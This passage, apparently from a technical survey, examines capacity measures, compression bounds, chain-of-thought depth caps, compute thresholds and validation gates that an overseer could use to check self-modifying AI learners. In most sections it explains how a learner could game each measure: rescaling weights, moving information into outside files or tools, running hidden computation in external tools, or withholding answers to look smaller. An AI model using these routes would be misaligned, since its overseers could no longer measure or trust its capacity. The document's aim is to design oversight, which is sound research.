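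The code takes about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. In the example above, going from four bits to one would cut the gap from about 2.1 nats to 0.7, ignoring rounding loss. The method beats even a hypothetical four-bit code with no rounding loss, and its bound improves as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens many times, the complexity penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, and the best bound came after about one pass. An overseer would want this kind of warning about a learner that keeps training on the same data.

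The method has two practical drawbacks. Calculating the code length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The guarantee also covers only the student, so an overseer would have to deploy the student instead of the teacher.

For a self-modifying learner, measuring the complexity of each change may be more practical than measuring that of the whole model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the update that further training makes to an existing model, because the earlier model and the update together determine the new one. This is valid if the earlier model did not depend on the data used for the bound. If a learner makes 100 successive updates using the same data, the overseer has to count all 100.

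### Weight norms and rank

An overseer can read weight norms directly from a trained network. Error bounds based on these norms multiply them across layers, because each layer can magnify differences in its input. If ten layers each double a difference, it grows by a factor of 1,024. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a norm-based bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent for a network with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10.

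Rank gives a more promising result. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and a low-rank matrix can be specified with far fewer values than it has entries. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, about 20,000 values are enough to specify it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) proves a bound under which the number of cases required can grow as width × rank × depth², ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network of width 1,000, rank 10 and depth 10, that product is a million, compared with 100 million for a bound that counts parameters.

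Ordinary training can favour low rank even when nothing in the objective explicitly penalizes rank. Ledent and colleagues explain that in a network whose layers only multiply by matrices, penalizing the squared weights of L layers is equivalent to penalizing the singular values of their product, each raised to the power 2/L. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. With two layers, singular values of 4 and 0 have the same penalty as 2 and 2. With ten layers, the penalty for 2 and 2 is 74% larger, so training favours the rank-1 matrix, with values 4 and 0.

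A learner could easily manipulate either measure. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so dividing all the weights just before such a layer by ten lowers their norm but leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. Low rank is harder to fake this way, but a learner could store information in the exact values of a few numbers, as the sine rules do with one parameter.

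### The local learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights. Some weight settings near a trained solution have a loss within ε of the solution's own. If the volume of these settings shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, ignoring logarithmic factors, λ is the local learning coefficient.

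For a single weight w with loss w², the acceptable values lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If all d weights in a network affect the loss quadratically, λ is d/2, and redundancy among them makes it smaller. In effect, the theory replaces the parameter count d in BIC with 2λ.

Researchers estimate the coefficient by letting the weights move randomly near the trained solution and recording the average rise in loss. They multiply this rise by m/ln m, where m is the number of training cases. With 50,000 cases and an average rise of 0.02, the estimate is about 92.

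An overseer could make this estimate before accepting a change, but the estimate would not bound the network's error. The theory describes Bayesian learners, which average over many weight settings, and its results hold in the limit of large samples. The estimate also depends on how far the random movement can go. If a learner made the weights before a normalization layer ten times larger, the network would give the same answers, but the same random steps would disturb it less, so the estimate could fall.

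### Prequential coding

Prequential coding measures how much a learner has to find out from its data. The learner predicts each label before training on it, and each prediction adds log₂(1/p) bits to the total, where p is the probability it gave the correct label. If it gives the correct labels of four examples probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is 4.8 bits. If the final network gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, the total for the same four examples is 0.3 bits. The difference, 4.5 bits, is the prequential regret.

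Regret separates learning from memorizing. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels were random, nobody could predict them, and each would take about 3.3 bits to encode. A network that then memorized them all would have a regret of about 166,000 bits. With real labels, the network's predictions improve during training and the regret is much smaller.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) tested regret on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100. The networks varied in depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and random seed. To save computation, the researchers divided the data into 40 blocks of increasing size and predicted each block after training on the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, measured in either loss or classification errors. On CIFAR-100,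 the correlations were also above 0.9. An estimate of how much the weights reveal about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with the two measures of the gap on CIFAR-10.

Three CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret. They had learned so little that their training accuracy was below 25%. A learner that never changes its predictions has zero regret, so low regret can mean either that a learner generalizes well or that it has learned nothing.

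The theory behind regret is weaker than the correlations. Someone with the images, the training program and the coded labels could rerun training and recover the network, so the coded labels must somehow contain the network. Qiu and colleagues isolate the network's share of the code by subtraction, which they call a heuristic because nobody can decode the network from that share alone. Yang and colleagues prove that expected regret is at least as large as one kind of description length, but only under a condition that nobody can check directly. They say the condition fails when a network memorizes strongly, which is when an overseer would most need it to hold.

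They also derive a bound on test error, but it permits an error of 100% however small the regret is, because it has to allow for descriptions that name which cases were in the training set. Such a description could answer every training case correctly and every test case incorrectly. Regret correlates with generalization in these experiments but does not usefully limit error.

### How small changes in training shift the measures

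Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether generalization measures stay stable when performance does. One of the measures was the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They changed only the optimizer or its learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and these changes barely affected test error.

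| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grew |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Began near 100,000 and fell steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Was around 0.1, with both rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | Began between 100,000 and 1,000,000, then fell about ten-thousandfold |

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training data. It slowly fell with the first optimizer and rose with Adam at the higher learning rate. Zhang and Louis also found that mislabelling some of the data raised the path norm at one Adam learning rate and lowered it at another, with a tenfold difference between the two rates.

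A PAC-Bayes measure with its prior centred on zero was less sensitive to such settings. But it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though test error differed greatly between them.

Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The training error of the compressed networks was large and rose towards their test error as the number of images increased, while the divergence, which is supposed to measure complexity, hardly changed. They conclude that these bounds are tight mainly because of the measured error of a compressed network, and may reflect the compression method more than the reason the original network generalizes.

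This criticism is a sound objection to the explanation, but the bounds are still valid. An overseer who only wants a limit on error does not need the complexity term to be the larger one. The flat divergence may also come partly from the test. If the number of directions stays fixed, the length of the code can hardly change, whereas Lotfi and colleagues choose that number to suit the task. The later code by Qiu and colleagues answers the criticism better because its length responds to the data. It was longer for models trained on text than on images, and very short for models trained on random strings, which contain nothing to learn.

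The optimizer can affect generalization, so Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond when a change of optimizer alters the network's predictions, but not when it alters only the scale of the weights. As a more stable alternative, they use a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the share of wrong labels. However, it cannot detect a change of optimizer, so it would miss a self-modification that made training worse.

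A bound can be even more stable if it does not depend on the learner. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove one that depends only on how evenly the source spreads probability over possible cases. It covers models of any size, as long as the order of the training cases does not affect the result. But if a source has a million equally likely cases, the bound requires on the order of a million examples, which is unrealistic for tasks as varied as programming.

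### Which measures could an overseer use?

| Measure | Can an overseer have it before accepting a change? | Does it limit error? | How could a learner lower it without becoming simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | Yes, by compressing the new network | Yes, for the compressed network | Move information into files or tools that the code leaves out |
| Requential code length | Yes, after a special training run | Yes, for the student | Hide information in the starting model or training program |
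| Weight norm | Yes, immediately | Not usefully for large networks | Rescale weights before a normalization layer |
| Rank | Yes, immediately | Only roughly, with unknown constants | Store information in very precise values |
| Local learning coefficient | Yes, as an estimate | No | Enlarge weights before a normalization layer |
| Prequential regret | Yes, if the overseer reruns training | No, it only correlates with error | See the labels beforehand, or learn nothing |

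Compressed size is the strongest of these measures because its guarantee covers every network the code can describe, however the learner found it. A learner that tries to minimize training error plus the penalty is lowering an upper limit on its error. The overseer still has to fix the code in advance, count everything that can change and use independent data. The compressed network can also perform worse than the original. In one experiment by Bazinet and colleagues, its test error on CIFAR-10 was 15.0%, compared with 5.8% for the original.

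Bazinet and colleagues also offer a way to check a change to a network without measuring complexity. If the old and new networks disagree on 100 of 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, the new one's error rate is at most about 1.3 percentage points higher, with 99% confidence. The method cannot be used to identify improvements, because a network that corrects many of the old one's mistakes also disagrees with it.

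Prequential regret may still be useful for diagnosis, as long as the learner has no incentive to lower it. None of the networks in the study by Yang and colleagues acted to lower its regret, so the correlation of 0.92 among them is weak evidence about a learner that chooses its own modifications to reduce regret.

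## Choosing a proxy that can be enforced

Nobody can compute the VC dimension of everything a coding agent could become, so a rule that limits capacity has to use a capacity proxy, a quantity that stands in for capacity and that an overseer can compute or meter. The proxy has to cover every solution the learner could reach, unlike the measures of effective complexity, which describe one trained solution at a time.

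### What a usable proxy needs

A usable proxy has to meet five requirements:

- The overseer can meter it from outside, without relying on the learner's own reports.
- It limits capacity from above. A rule based on a typical value would let through some learners with far more capacity than intended.
- It stays valid when parts are combined. Wang and colleagues call a proxy "envelope-valid" if the union of all designs that score at most K has a VC dimension of at most K. A proxy can be right about every design separately and still fail this test.
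- It is hard to game, meaning that a learner cannot cheaply lower the number while keeping the capacity.
- A system that obeys the limit can still do useful work.

| Proxy | Can an overseer meter it? | Does it limit capacity from above? | Does it stay valid in combination? | Cheapest way around it | Can a system within the limit be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Yes | Only with depth and type of unit also fixed | Only within one network | Add layers, or save text instead | Yes |
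| All stored bits | Yes, if the overseer knows every store | Yes | Yes | Save something outside the count | Yes, but only with a limit too high to guarantee much |
| Bits changed since an approved version | Yes | Yes, for the changes | Yes | Refer to outside content | Yes |
| Bits memorized per parameter | Only with long training runs | No | No | Change where or how the network stores things | Yes |
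| Rank of added weights | Yes | Only with matrix size and precision also fixed | Ranks add up | Merge an update and start another | Yes |
| Length of self-written code | Yes | Yes, for the code alone | Only if added to all other stores | Move content into data files | Yes |
| Number of memories or tools | Yes | No | No | Write longer entries | Yes |
| Total step size in training | Yes, if the overseer runs the training | No, it limits the average gap | No | Rescale the weights | Rarely |
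| Opaque serial depth (computation between pieces of readable text) | Yes, from the design | No | Yes, if the parts exchange only text | Run the computation in an outside tool | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes, from hardware records | Not usefully | Amounts add up | Edit text instead of weights | Yes |
| Inference compute | Yes | No | Amounts add up | Look up saved answers | Yes, but it may solve fewer hard tasks |

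### Parameter count

The sine rules, with one parameter and infinite VC dimension, already show that parameter count does not limit capacity in general. Better results are available for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W parameters and L layers lies between

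c × W × L × log(W/L) and C × W × L × log W

where c and C are constants. At the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many layers can therefore have roughly ten times the capacity.

Depth matters because a network can store many labels in the digits of one number. The proof of the lower limit uses this trick:

1. Write m yes-or-no labels as the binary digits of a single parameter, and do the same for n parameters.
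2. Let each input name one of these parameters and one digit position. The first layer picks out the parameter.
3. The later layers strip off its digits in turn, and the network outputs the digit in the named position.

Changing the n parameters can produce any labelling of the m × n inputs. With m = 16 and n = 1,000, the simplest version of the construction has 1,514 parameters, 83 layers and a VC dimension of at least 16,000.

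An earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues suggested a constant times W log W as a limit for ReLU networks, where W is the number of parameters. This leaves out depth, so a learner could become more complex and still pass the check by rearranging the same number of parameters into more layers. The formula would be correct for units that output only a few fixed levels, because depth then makes no difference. A rule based on parameter count therefore also has to fix the number of layers and the type of unit. Such a rule still doesn't cover anything an agent stores as text or code.

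### All stored bits

A limit on storage avoids these problems. A learner with b editable bits has a VC dimension of at most b, however its parts interact, provided nothing outside those bits affects its output. The limit is therefore envelope-valid for any type of network or program.

An overseer can enforce such a limit with ordinary tools. The learner runs in a virtual machine with a fixed-size disk and no other place to save anything, and the overseer restores the rest of the machine from a saved image after each task. The hard part is blocking the other ways information can persist, such as in shared repositories and the memories of other models.

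The resulting guarantee is nearly useless for a system of realistic size. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, so the description-length bound requires about 555 billion independent cases to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Rounding the weights to four bits would reduce this to about 139 billion. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored its agents on few tasks, and a cap low enough to give a meaningful guarantee with so few would be too small for a language model.

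### Bits changed since an approved version

The overseer needs far fewer independent test cases when counting only what has changed since an approved version, as in the bound on further training in the previous section. This requires choosing the approved version before drawing the test data. The table gives the number of cases needed for a gap of 0.1 at δ = 0.05.

| What may change | Bits | Cases needed |
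|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a billion-parameter model | 16 billion | 555 billion |
| An add-on of 550,000 weights | 8.8 million | 305 million |
| A patch of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 277,000 |
| 13 weights | 208 | 7,400 |

Even a 13-weight change can matter. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 weights, 26 bytes in total, on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The resulting model solved 91% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. On harder benchmarks, the same approach kept 90% of the improvement from training while changing a thousandth as many parameters.

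GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, just enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 208 bits. But it appeared in 2021, three years before Qwen2.5, so the frozen model may already have learned from the problems. The guarantee would need problems written after the model was fixed. It would also require fixing in advance how the 13 numbers act on the larger network.

In the experiment, 26 bytes of changes were enough for a high score. A limit on changed bits can therefore allow useful learning, but it is a poor way to restrain capability. The frozen model presumably had most of the necessary ability already, and the small change enabled it to use that ability.

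The training method strongly affects how many bits a learner needs. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. At 16 bits per weight, updates that large would raise the number of cases needed for a gap of 0.1 to between about 720,000 and 7.2 million. A tight limit therefore also favours some training methods over others.

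The overseer can measure changes in bits by keeping the approved version read-only, storing everything new in a patch, and measuring the patch's size after compressing it with a fixed tool. The overseer has to compare each new version with the approved version rather than the most recent one, so that a series of small changes counts in full.

A 100-character patch can download a multi-gigabyte file. Like any other component, that file has to count towards the complexity limit unless it existed before the data were drawn and can never change. Even when the statistics are sound, a tiny patch may change the system's behaviour completely.

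### Bits memorized per parameter

Most of the bits in a network's weights do not seem to hold retrievable data, which suggests that the storage limit is too pessimistic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data small language models can store. They trained the models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Because the sequences share no pattern, if a trained model's predictions let someone encode a sequence in 200 bits instead of 704, the model must have stored 504 bits about it.

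The researchers increased the dataset size until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model would hold 3.6 billion bits, and the cases needed for a gap of 0.1 would fall from 555 billion to about 125 billion, which is still far too many. The substitution is also invalid. Morris and colleagues point out that their figure is a lower limit on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store data. A self-modifying learner might also write its weights directly instead of training them, as in the digit-storing network above.

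Later experiments show how much the figure depends on the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the test on small sets of weights added to a frozen model.

| What they trained | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|
| All weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| A large adapter on all layers | 3.40 |
| A small adapter on the layers that process each token separately | 3.06 |
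| An adapter of about the same size on the attention layers | 2.03 |
| 190 trainable vectors placed before the input | 0.19 |

The gap between the two placements was larger on a pretrained model with half a billion parameters (2.27 bits versus 0.53). Readings were also 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels.

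One of Tan and colleagues' results poses a particular problem for a limit based on such measurements. An adapter on a randomly initialized network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small for it to predict any token confidently. When the researchers added one trainable number to scale the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter. A learner could make the same change after an overseer had measured its capacity, and the earlier measurement would then be too low by a factor of more than four.

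The measurement is more useful for diagnosis. Morris and colleagues found that the peak of double descent came where the information in the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity in bits, so an overseer could use the measurement to check whether a component is near that peak. The measurement can also indicate how much a training method stores about particular examples. When Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training data for a task, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so never received a reward for it.

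Outsiders may be able to estimate a model's undisclosed size from how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes. Earlier work puts factual storage at roughly two to four bits per parameter, so an estimate could be off by a factor of two. A model could also appear smaller if it declined to answer questions it could answer correctly. Such a test might reveal that a model is much larger than its developer claims, but it could not enforce a precise cap.

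### Rank, code length and library size

Other proxies measure one part of a learner, which is convenient when an overseer lets only that part change. Most of these proxies are effectively limits on bits.

The rank of the added weights is a natural measure of complexity for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about the loss and the target, that the error above the best achievable is at most of order r × d × log n / n, and that no method can improve on r × d / n by more than a constant factor. Here r is the rank, d is the width of the matrix and n is the number of training examples. With r = 8, d = 4,096 and a million examples, r × d / n is 0.033.

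Doubling the rank doubles that limit. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) instead finds that the generalization gap grows with the square root of r/n for adapters with random factors, so doubling the rank raises it by about 41%. Both results support rank as a rough guide to how much data an update needs, but neither covers a learner that merges each update into its weights and then starts another. A hundred updates of rank 8 to the same matrix can produce a total change of rank 800, so an overseer has to measure the rank of the total change. The precision of each number also needs a limit, because extra digits can carry more information.

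The length of the code a learner writes for itself is easy to measure, but a limit on characters rewards one-letter names and missing comments, which make the code harder for people to check. Counting the elements of the parsed program would remove this incentive, since a variable counts the same whatever its name. Constants and text strings would still have to count by length, or the learner could put a table of answers into one of them.

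Limiting the number of entries does not limit the complexity of a memory or tool library, because one entry can be as long as a book. In an earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues proposed corpus size as the proxy for retrieval systems and function-library size for agents that use tools. Both can work if size is measured in total bits. An agent needs far fewer bits if it chooses from a library that people fixed in advance. Choosing 10 tools from 1,000 takes about 78 bits, which requires about 2,900 cases for a gap of 0.1, no matter how complicated the tools are. Writing ten new tools of 1,000 characters each would take 80,000 bits and about 2.8 million cases. A large fixed library therefore gives a learner many abilities with relatively few cases, but the learner cannot invent a tool that nobody thought to include.

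### Total step size

A limit on total step size restrains training without limiting what the network can represent. The bound on the expected generalization gap that Wang and colleagues prove for non-convex losses, mentioned earlier, is in full

(2 × L × G / m) × M × e^(βM)

As before, M is the sum of the step sizes, m is the number of training cases and β limits how sharply the loss can curve. L and G limit how fast the loss can change as the weights change. If the steps are small, one training case can move the weights only a limited distance, so the final network cannot depend too heavily on that case.

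The exponential factor keeps the permitted total step size very small. If L, G and β are all 1 and there are 10,000 cases, keeping the bound at 0.1 allows a total of about 4.7. With a million cases, the total rises only to about 8.7. Training for 10,000 steps of size 0.01 gives a total of 100, which makes e^(βM) about 10^43. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the total constant as data accumulate, so that the bound falls in proportion to 1/m. Such a limit might suit a brief adjustment to an existing network, but it rules out most training from scratch.

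The unit of measurement is also arbitrary. Shrinking the weights before a normalization layer lowers their norm without changing the network's outputs, but a training step of the same size then changes the network much more. The constants L, G and β would also change, so an overseer would have to recalculate them for every design. Edits to prompts, code or memory involve no training steps, so an agent that improves itself through such edits, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, would use none of its budget.

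### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures how much step-by-step computation a system can do without writing anything readable. Language models often work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, which people and other models can monitor. In an ordinary transformer, information can pass from the last layer back to the first only through the tokens the model writes, so a long calculation has to pass through the text.

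Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each and find the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the chain, so adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds of adding in pairs. Nobody knows how to find the shortest possible chain for a large network, so they calculate an upper limit. They get 4,490 by hand for the smallest Gemma 3 model they studied and 11,662 for the largest. Their automatic calculator takes a few seconds and gives figures about 28% higher, which are still valid upper limits.

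Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240, while doubling the layers doubles the total. If the model could feed its internal state back to itself 1,000 times without producing text, the depth would be about 5.2 million. Among the openly available chain-of-thought models they examined, none exceeds 17,000. A cap at several times that figure would leave current designs alone and exclude long hidden reasoning.

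The measured depth does not increase when the parts of a system exchange only text, as when a model saves notes in plain words and reads them later, or when agents send each other written messages. But the depth can grow with every cycle if an agent can store internal states, read them back, process them further and save the result. A simple rule for a self-modifying learner would therefore be to allow persistent memory only in readable form.

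Deciding what counts as readable is difficult. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as readable if pretraining taught the model to use them as people do, no later change added tokens with new meanings, and developers did not train the model to use them as a code for another kind of data. An overseer can check these conditions from the design and training plan, before training begins. But ordinary reinforcement learning may make the text unintelligible without changing the measured depth.

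This judgement can greatly change a model's measured depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that writes all its tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 steps. Its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the drafts between steps count as readable, and roughly 48 times as large if they do not.

Depth is also an imperfect guide to how easy a system is to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth figure to a flaw in their definition, because the figure comes from long chains of operations that do very little computation. They also discuss OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater depth may have made the model harder to monitor, but the public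 evidence does not establish the cause.

Sheffield and colleagues also leave a gap for coding agents, because they do not count computers that a model uses through tool calls as part of the system. An agent could write a program that does a long calculation on one of those computers and returns only the answer. People can read the program, but if it trains another neural network, its code reveals little about what that network learns.

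A cap on depth serves a different purpose from a cap on capacity. An agent that saves written answers to every task it has seen can have a very large VC dimension without any increase in depth. Capping depth would help people inspect the agent's reasoning, but it would not make the agent's test scores more trustworthy.

### Training compute and the law

Regulators have mostly chosen to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and records from chips and data centres provide a check. For language models, a common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

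The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models that pass the threshold must evaluate them and report serious incidents, among other duties, but the Act does not prohibit further growth. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

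A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The total includes computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This is useful for regulating a learner that keeps training itself, because many small updates can together exceed the threshold.

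These thresholds are meant to identify models that may be highly capable, not to limit what a model can represent. Even for that purpose, they become less accurate over time. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

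Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. An unchanged threshold would then exclude some models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while still covering models that had become ordinary.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the European threshold. If a much larger model wrote or selected those tokens, the small one could gain abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed this by also covering models distilled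 from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. A rule could instead add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's, but every small model distilled from a large one would then count as a frontier model.

A system can also improve without training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its scaffold, so its training compute did not change. European guidelines from July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Edits to prompts, tools and memory would never reach that threshold, however much they changed what the system could do.

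Inference compute, the computation a system uses while working on tasks, would capture some of these gains. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts both increase it, and an overseer can enforce a limit by stopping the program. This limit restricts capability more directly than most other proxies. But it does not limit capacity, since looking up a saved answer takes almost no computation. A strict limit could encourage a learner to store more answers instead of working them out, which would make its scores on familiar tasks less informative.

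## Testing each self-modification before accepting it

A capacity proxy cannot show whether a particular change is an improvement. A validation gate tests each self-modification on held-out data and accepts it only if it does well enough. But a self-modifying learner may use the gate hundreds of times, and each test is another chance for a bad change to pass by luck.

### The two-part rule

Wang and colleagues combine a validation gate with a capacity cap. Their rule requires a training sample and a separate validation sample, both drawn independently from the same unchanging source. It works as follows:

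1. Before looking at the validation cases, the overseer fixes a family of rules with VC dimension at most K. The learner's starting class must lie inside this family.
2. The overseer calculates a margin ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every rule in the family is within ε of its true risk. The uniform convergence bound gives ε = C × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of validation cases. The overseer also chooses τ, the smallest real improvement worth accepting.
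3. The learner proposes a change and finds the rule with the lowest training error in its new class.
4. The gate rejects the change if the new class contains any rule outside the family.
5. Otherwise, the gate accepts the change only if the new rule's validation error is at least 2ε + τ below the old rule's.

Each accepted change then lowers the true risk by at least τ. To see why, write V(h) for the validation error of a rule h and suppose that all the validation errors are within ε of the true risks. The new rule's true risk is at most V(new) + ε. The gate ensures that V(new) is at most V(old) − 2ε − τ, and V(old) is at most R(old) + ε. Putting these together,

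R(new) ≤ V(new) + ε ≤ V(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

The margin appears twice because luck may have flattered the new rule and also made the old one look worse than it is.

The margin covers every rule in the family at once, so the learner can reuse the validation cases any number of times without raising the failure probability. The paper's main text requires only that the family and the thresholds not depend on those cases. An appendix also requires fresh data if the learner tuned its proposals on the validation cases. This extra condition is unnecessary because the proof already covers any rule in the family, including one chosen to fit those cases.

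The test is very demanding. With a constant of 1, a cap of 100, 10,000 validation cases and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10, so a change must lower the validation error by more than 0.20, even if τ is zero. A learner that starts with an error rate of 50% could pass this test at most twice. The Darwin Gödel Machine's total improvement of 30 percentage points on SWE-bench would allow only one accepted change. Accepting a real gain of two percentage points would require more than a million validation cases.

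The revised theorem also guarantees that, under the two-part rule, the final hypothesis is close to the best in the learner's final class. The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that the final hypothesis would be close to the best in the whole capped family. That cannot hold in general, since a learner that starts with one poor hypothesis and never proposes a change will keep that hypothesis. The two-part rule can therefore keep a learner from getting worse without ensuring that it improves.

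The 2025 version included a toy experiment with 150 training points, 35% of them with flipped labels, repeated with five random seeds. A learner that followed the two-part rule ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that did not. The revised paper omits the experiment and reports no others. Five runs on one small synthetic problem were weak evidence. The theorem is also of little use at that scale, because with 150 validation cases and a cap of only 5, it would require a gain above 0.46.

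### Tests that need no cap

An overseer can also limit how much the learner finds out about the validation cases. For N candidates fixed in advance, the margin for hold-out selection is √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)). With n = 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.014 for one candidate and 0.023 for 1,000.

A self-modifying learner does not fix its candidates in advance. But suppose its proposer is deterministic and sees only whether the gate accepted or rejected each change:

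1. The first candidate does not depend on the validation cases at all.
2. The second depends on one verdict, so there are two possibilities. The third depends on two verdicts, so there are four.
3. By the hundredth round there are 2^99 possible candidates. Adding up all the rounds and including the starting version gives 2^100.

Someone could in principle list all of these candidates before drawing the validation cases, so the formula for fixed candidates applies with N = 2^100, and the margin is 0.060. A randomized proposer gets the same guarantee if its random choices are independent of the validation cases, because the argument holds for each random seed separately.

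| What the margin has to cover | Margin | Gain a change must show |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, fixed in advance | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 candidates, fixed in advance | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 100 rounds in which the learner sees only "accept" or "reject" | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| Every rule in a family of VC dimension 100 | 0.101 | 0.20 |

The count can be much smaller because most sequences of verdicts are impossible. At a margin of 0.044, each accepted change lowers the validation error by at least 0.088, which can happen at most 11 times before the error reaches zero. Only about 10^15 candidates are then possible in 100 rounds, instead of 10^30, and a margin of 0.044 is large enough to cover them. The refined count reduces the margin more in longer runs. For 1,000 rounds, it reduces the margin from 0.187 to 0.054.

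Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used this kind of argument in *The Ladder* (2015) to design leaderboards for machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. So competitors can submit many entries but learn something new about the hidden data only a few times.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that tells an analyst more than whether a change passed or failed. It calculates each requested result on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and counts the answer against a limited budget. An analyst can request a great many results as long as few of them expose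 overfitting. For a self-modifying learner, the budget would last longest if most proposed modifications improved the training score without overfitting.

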